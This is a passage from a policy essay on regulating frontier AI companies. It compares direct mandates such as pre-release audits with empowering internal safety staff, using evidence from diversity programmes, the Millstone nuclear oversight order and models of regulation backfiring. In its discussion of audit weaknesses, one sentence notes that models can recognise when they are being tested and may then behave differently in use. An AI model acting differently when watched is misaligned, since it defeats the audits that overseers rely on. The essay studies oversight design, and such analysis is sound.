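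Other schemes of this kind have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, but many of the improvements had happened before it began. An effort in Boston to get managers to clean up the Charles River succeeded, but much of the success came from inspections and enforcement. Coglianese and Nash recommended using these strategies more widely, though not as the main means of environmental protection.

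Companies' promises to police themselves also seem to depend on enforcement. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had made this commitment under the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

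This is a problem for reforming reckless companies by strengthening their cautious staff, because the companies that most need the reform are the least likely to carry it out. It also fits the evidence from banks, where risk committees seemed to help only banks that had chosen to have one.

### Putting someone in charge

American employment law offers a better test of whether putting a specific employee in charge makes a difference. In 1971 the federal government ordered its contractors to write affirmative action plans, with goals for employing women and minorities. Each contractor also had to appoint someone with the "authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to carry out the plan. This rule empowers insiders and is similar in spirit to the provisions for AI risk officers in Europe's Code of Practice.

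*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined federal figures on who held management jobs with a survey of when each workplace adopted seven common measures. The table gives each group's average share of management jobs just before workplaces adopted a measure, and the share the study estimated would result.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
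|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Mentoring | 21.6% → 21.5% | 1.7% → 2.1% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Networking groups | 19.3% → 20.6% | 1.4% → 1.4% | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |
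| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |

Committees and full-time staff were the only measures that helped all three groups. Training, which aims to change how managers think, did almost nothing on its own. It worked better for white women at workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for results. Kalev and colleagues prefer an explanation from the sociologist Max Weber. If a goal is everyone's job, managers with sales targets will neglect it, whereas a specialist will keep asking about it.

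The workplaces chose when to adopt these measures, so a chief executive who wanted more women in management might have both appointed the staff and promoted the women. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, and got similar results when they left out workplaces that never adopted the measure. Both checks make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The federal figures count everyone above a first-line supervisor as a manager, so the study can't show whether anyone reached the top.

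Winning a federal contract, which required a company to have a plan, didn't by itself increase the share of women or black people in management. But about a third of the contractors underwent a compliance review, in which officials examined their employment practices, and these reviews increased the shares of white women and black men. Training also worked better under federal oversight. It was followed by more white women and black men in management at contractors, but by fewer women managers at other companies.

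Full-time staff, by contrast, increased the share of black managers at companies both with and without federal contracts, but by more at those without. Perhaps a company that appoints someone voluntarily is more willing to listen to them than one that does so because the government requires it.

A companion study, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006), comes closest to making this comparison. It used a survey of more than 800 workplaces to compare compliance reviews with discrimination lawsuits. A lawsuit makes discrimination expensive and leaves the company to work out how to stop. After a review, officials ask the company to change the hiring or promotion procedures that cause problems. They can't sue, but they can bar the company from federal contracts.

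Reviews and lawsuits both put more women and black people into management, but the reviews had stronger and longer effects. Reviews that began in the 1970s still made a difference in the 1990s, probably because they had permanently changed the companies' routines. But reviews that began in the 1980s, after the Reagan administration had cut back regulation, had smaller and briefer effects. Lawsuits worked about as well as before, since a president can't change the courts as quickly as he can change a government department.

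Neither method is purely a direct mandate or purely a way of empowering insiders, but the result suggests that changing how a company makes decisions can achieve more than penalising it afterwards, provided that the regulator keeps checking. Rules that depend on an agency's commitment are also easier to undo. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 order that was the basis for the federal affirmative action programme.

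### When having an office counts as obeying the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career explaining how symbolic compliance comes about. In her fullest account, *Working Law* (2016), the process starts with vague civil rights statutes, which forbid discrimination but specify little about what an employer must do to avoid it. Employers respond with measures that outsiders can see, such as a written policy, an equal opportunity office and a complaint procedure. Personnel managers and lawyers then recommend these measures to other employers as legal requirements.

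Judges often find it hard to tell why one person didn't get a promotion, but they can easily see that the employer has an equal-opportunity policy and an office to administer it. Edelman argued that judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, and that companies thus helped to define the law that was supposed to restrain them.

Harassment law shows how this can hurt an employee. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 1998, an employer can defend itself against some claims about a supervisor's harassment by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. An employee who stayed silent because she expected the procedure to fail may therefore lose a case she could have won if the employer had no procedure.

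A weak safety committee could protect an AI company in the same way. In the earlier example of a $30 million delay, managers had a 50 percent chance of paying the penalty if they didn't wait, so it had to exceed $60 million to make them wait. If a court would treat the company's safety committee as proof of reasonable care, and this lowered the chance to 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million. The law that created the committee would then have made a dangerous launch more likely, unless the committee itself did something to stop it.

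The reply to Edelman is that people hired for show may start to do the job. According to Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, strict enforcement and vague rules led employers to hire anti-discrimination specialists in the 1970s. When the Reagan administration curtailed enforcement in the early 1980s, companies kept their anti-discrimination programmes because these specialists defended them as good management instead of legal compliance.

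But a department can survive by becoming harmless. Kalev and colleagues mention critics who say diversity trainers broadened their subject to include groups such as parents and smokers, which drew attention away from the people civil rights law protects. The figures on who became a manager are therefore better evidence of influence than survival. Edelman's own research with Stephen Petterson also supports a modest version of the reply, finding that equal opportunity offices didn't increase diversity by themselves but did expand recruitment programmes that increased it.

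Edelman's argument is therefore a stronger reason to deny companies legal credit for merely having such an office than to avoid creating one. A court could instead ask for cases in which the office changed a decision that management wanted to make.

### The reactors that couldn't restart

The American nuclear regulator once made a company's treatment of cautious employees a condition of operating its reactors. By 1996, all three of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's reactors at Millstone, Connecticut, were shut down, and inspectors were finding many safety deficiencies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996), internal reviews since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers failed to solve the problems they identified and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns instead of rewarding them. Employees and others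 were taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the regulator, which took this as a sign that the company's own procedures had failed.

In October 1996 the commission ordered that, before restarting any reactor, the company had to write and carry out a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them, and hire an outside organisation, approved by the commission, to monitor this work. The monitors could go anywhere on the site, investigate alleged retaliation and survey the staff. They reported to the commission and the company at the same time, so managers couldn't soften the findings first. A separate order, from August, required independent checks of the company's work to correct problems with the plant itself.

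The October order combined both approaches by directly mandating that employees be able to object. The company couldn't sell electricity from the Millstone reactors until it satisfied the regulator that staff could speak freely, and it lost money every day until then. The order also avoided the main weakness of whistleblower law, which leaves one employee to pursue a case that may take years.

The commission allowed one reactor to restart in June 1998. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) reported for the commission's staff that the company was now investigating concerns thoroughly and protecting the identities of those who raised them. Allegations to the regulator had fallen substantially in the previous four to five months, and surveys of employees were positive. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (1999),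 the commission ended the compulsory oversight in March 1999, although its chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, disagreed in part.

Allegations can also fall because people are afraid, but the surveys and the outsiders' reports make that less likely here. The improvement was incomplete. A case of possible retaliation arose in the summer of 1997, while the outsiders were on site. In January 1999 Jackson also ordered an independent review of dismissals at Millstone in 1996, after the agency's inspector general questioned how the agency had handled concerns about them (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999)).

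Short and Toffel would expect a company like Millstone to break its promises, since it had a poor record and was acting under threat. But the regulator sent in outsiders and kept the reactors closed until it was satisfied, rather than relying on a promise. With only one plant and no comparison, we can't tell how much the oversight added to the effect of the threat of staying shut. The method also requires a regulator that can keep a plant closed, and no American AI regulator has comparable power over a frontier developer's models.

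### Why bind every AI company?

A safety officer can delay their own company's launch but not its rivals' launches. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is why voluntary safety commitments fail. A company that spends longer on testing releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would have funded its next model. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping one of its safety commitments, saying it didn't feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

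Competition weakens cautious employees by making delay more expensive. Suppose waiting would cost a company $30 million, including $20 million from customers who would switch to a rival that launches first. If a direct mandate makes the rival wait too, the delay costs only $10 million, and a penalty one-third as large is enough to make management listen to its safety team. A direct mandate can therefore strengthen safety staff even if it has no provisions about them. This advantage disappears if the rival operates where the mandate doesn't apply.

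Even if every company had its own safety officer, the public would still be exposed to the least cautious company. If five companies each had a dangerous model ready, and each officer independently had an 80 percent chance of stopping it, the chance that all five models would be stopped is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Insiders may also share their colleagues' blind spots. Even an excellent safety officer has no authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. OpenAI's committee can halt a model, but the standard it applies binds only OpenAI.

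Advocates of mandatory pre-release audits want to replace these separate judgements with a common one. In the usual version, the government or an expert body sets a safety standard for the largest developers. Before a release, the developer submits a safety case showing that the system meets the standard, and an independent auditor examines it. A regulator can block the release if the case is too weak, and the developer has to report serious incidents afterwards. This puts the burden of proof on the company. In the Monday launch example, the company would have to explain the odd result to the auditor before launching, and the safety team wouldn't have to show that it was dangerous.

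Audits also have weaknesses. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and many of them depend on AI companies for contracts or access. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so a good score may not predict how they will behave in use. An audit before public release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Auditors rely on what the company's staff tell them, so they will learn less if engineers are afraid to talk.

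### What if the government gets it wrong?

The main objection to direct mandates in AI is that the people who write them know too little, and what they do know soon goes out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on the theory that the models with the most training would be the most capable. OpenAI's next major model, o1, came out around the time of the veto and gained much of its ability by spending longer on a problem before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at coding and mathematics than many of the leading models, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

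Updating the threshold might not help, because there are many defensible ways to count computing operations. For instance, a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Companies could then arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

This is a strong argument against writing a technical measure into a statute, but a weaker one against mandates in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. The rules would often cover a company's conduct as well as its models, such as how it protects its secrets or watches for sabotage. They say requirements of very different strictness would fit this structure. A mandatory audit could be one.

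A mandate can also make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist adds to it. If the law sets a safety minimum only for the specialist's finished product, the developer can invest less in safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

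An example with simple numbers shows how this happens. Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies share equally, and adding x points costs a company x²/40 million dollars. Without regulation, each adds 10 points, because the eleventh would cost it more than the $0.5 million it would earn. The product reaches 20 points, and each company makes a profit of

0.5 × 20 − 10²/40 = $7.5 million.

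Now the law requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 18 points of safety. If the developer adds none, the specialist has to add all 18. That costs the specialist $8.1 million and brings in $9 million, so it is still worth doing. The developer also receives $9 million, without spending anything. The product ends up with 18 points instead of 20.

The mandate backfires because it is weak. In the model, a mandate backfires only if it requires no more than the companies would have reached anyway, and never if it applies only to the developer. Well-chosen minimums for both companies can benefit both. In the example, if the developer must reach 12 points and the finished product 24, each company adds 12 points and makes $8.4 million. Each would have liked to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and under the law they no longer have to rely on trust.

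These results depend on several assumptions. In the model, safety is a single number that everyone can measure, and the law is strictly enforced. The companies care only about profit, share revenue in fixed proportions, and know the rules before they invest. The specialist can only add to the developer's work, though in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Revenue also rises with safety, which is plausible for faults that customers notice. But customers may pay little to avoid a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, so a developer may already be doing little to prevent one and have less to cut back. The model also has no rival developers, so it leaves out competition, which is the best reason for a mandate.

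The model is therefore a reason not to regulate only those who use or adapt AI systems. Pre-release audits would apply to developers, so the model isn't evidence against such audits.

Mark proposes a way to use the industry's knowledge without leaving each company to judge itself. AI companies would fund a self-regulating body supervised by a government agency, much like the one that oversees American securities dealers. Its board would include company representatives and independent directors, and safety researchers on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules. Cautious insiders could then influence the standard for the whole industry, which they can't do from inside one company. But the companies would choose which researchers to lend and would hold board seats, so the body could easily settle on whatever its least cautious members would accept.

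### When each approach is the better choice

A direct mandate works better when experts agree on what counts as safe, outsiders can check it, and the answer changes slowly. It also works better when companies are racing each other or when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, since insiders then have to argue against their employer's interest. Giving insiders more power makes more sense when the danger is new and staff will see it long before a regulator could write a rule about it. This works best if the company would bear much of the loss itself, as with the bank whose risk managers reviewed mortgages, and if the insider has one specific decision to make and could find another job.

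Frontier AI has some features from each list. Companies are racing and much of the harm would fall on outsiders, but the dangers are new and most of the knowledge is inside the companies. That is a reason to combine the approaches, and the example of the five companies shows what that could add. Suppose the law requires all five to use the same test, which has an 80 percent chance of detecting the danger. Because a test that misses the danger at one company misses it at the others too, there is a 20 percent chance that it goes undetected at all five.

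| Rule | Chance that no dangerous model is released | Average number of dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| A safety officer at each company | 33% | 1 |
| A common test | 80% | 1 |
| Both | 87% | 0.2 |

If a single release could cause a disaster, the common test is much better than the officers. If each release does separate harm, the two are equally good, because the test fails less often but lets through all five models when it fails. Using both the test and the officers cuts the average number of dangerous releases by four-fifths. This assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent of each other and of the test's. If the officers approve whatever passes the test, they add nothing, so the law has to let them object on other grounds.

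The results of the planning laws and of diversity training under federal oversight give some support for combining such rules with direct mandates. Thaw's study of data breaches gives weaker support. The Millstone order went furthest, because it made the company's income depend on whether its employees could object.

An AI law could similarly forbid developers to release a model until an independent auditor had examined every serious unexplained result, and give engineers a protected right to take such results to the auditor themselves. If a rival was subject to the same law, the product team in the Monday launch example could no longer argue that the rival would gain four weeks by skipping the work. The auditor would also hear about the odd result even if it wasn't on an official list of tests and management preferred not to mention it.
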